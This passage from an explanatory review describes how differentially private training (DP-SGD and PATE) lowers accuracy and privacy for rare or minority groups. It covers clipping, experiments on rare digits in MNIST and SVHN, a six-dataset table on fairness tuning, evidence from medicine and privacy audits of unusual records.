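*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses this for a small neural network. In its upper bound on a group's error, the part from privacy noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data and grows with stronger clipping. Training first on public data does not reliably solve the problem, because it helps less when the public and private data have different features.

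Setting the clip limit automatically can further reduce accuracy for minority groups. As the model learns the majority's data, the majority's gradients shrink, and a limit that shrinks with them can become too low for the minority's gradients. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* sets a minimum for the limit, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing class by more than 10 percentage points.

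### Measuring the gap

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compares how the two methods treat a rare class. The researchers kept only 500 training images of the digit 8 in MNIST, compared with 5,000 of each other digit. At epsilons of 0.5, 5 and 15, PATE with 50 teachers was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s. On SVHN, where they halved the number of 8s, both methods classified fewer than 5% of them correctly.

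PATE did best with ten teachers. With 250 teachers on MNIST, accuracy on the rare digit fell almost to zero because each teacher had only about two examples of it.

Later work has tested how DP-SGD affects accuracy for different groups of people. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the accuracy gap between groups might disappear if developers chose training settings specifically for private models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six datasets at an epsilon of 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. The table shows whether DP-SGD significantly widened the gap between two groups, and whether tuning the private model then narrowed it.

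| Dataset and task | Groups | Did privacy widen the gap? | Did tuning narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | Men and women | Yes | Yes |
| LSAC, bar exam results | Men and women | No | Yes |
| Compas, re-arrest | Men and women | Yes | Yes, to the non-private level or better |
| ACSEmployment, employment | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No |
| CelebA, gender in photographs | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
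| MNIST, digits | 2s and rare 8s | Yes | No |

Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets but did not reliably make the models fairer. The results also depended on the measure. For employment, the accuracy gap did not widen significantly, but the AUC gap did. Demelius and colleagues also tested a version of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor to preserve their direction, which helped only sometimes.

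Much less evidence comes from medicine. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies and found only five that examined fairness. The effects varied with the type of data and the task. In one study of speech disorders, differential privacy harmed some age groups more than others. Most evaluations compared only two groups at a time, so they could miss problems specific to, for example, older women.

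Rare groups can also have less privacy in practice. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes an audit on coloured digits, where most even digits were one colour and most odd digits another. When the target record had the unusual colour for its class, the audit measured an epsilon of at least 1.145, compared with 0.043 for a record with the usual colour. A defence that filters out some training records removed more of the unusual images, and the model's accuracy on those groups fell further.
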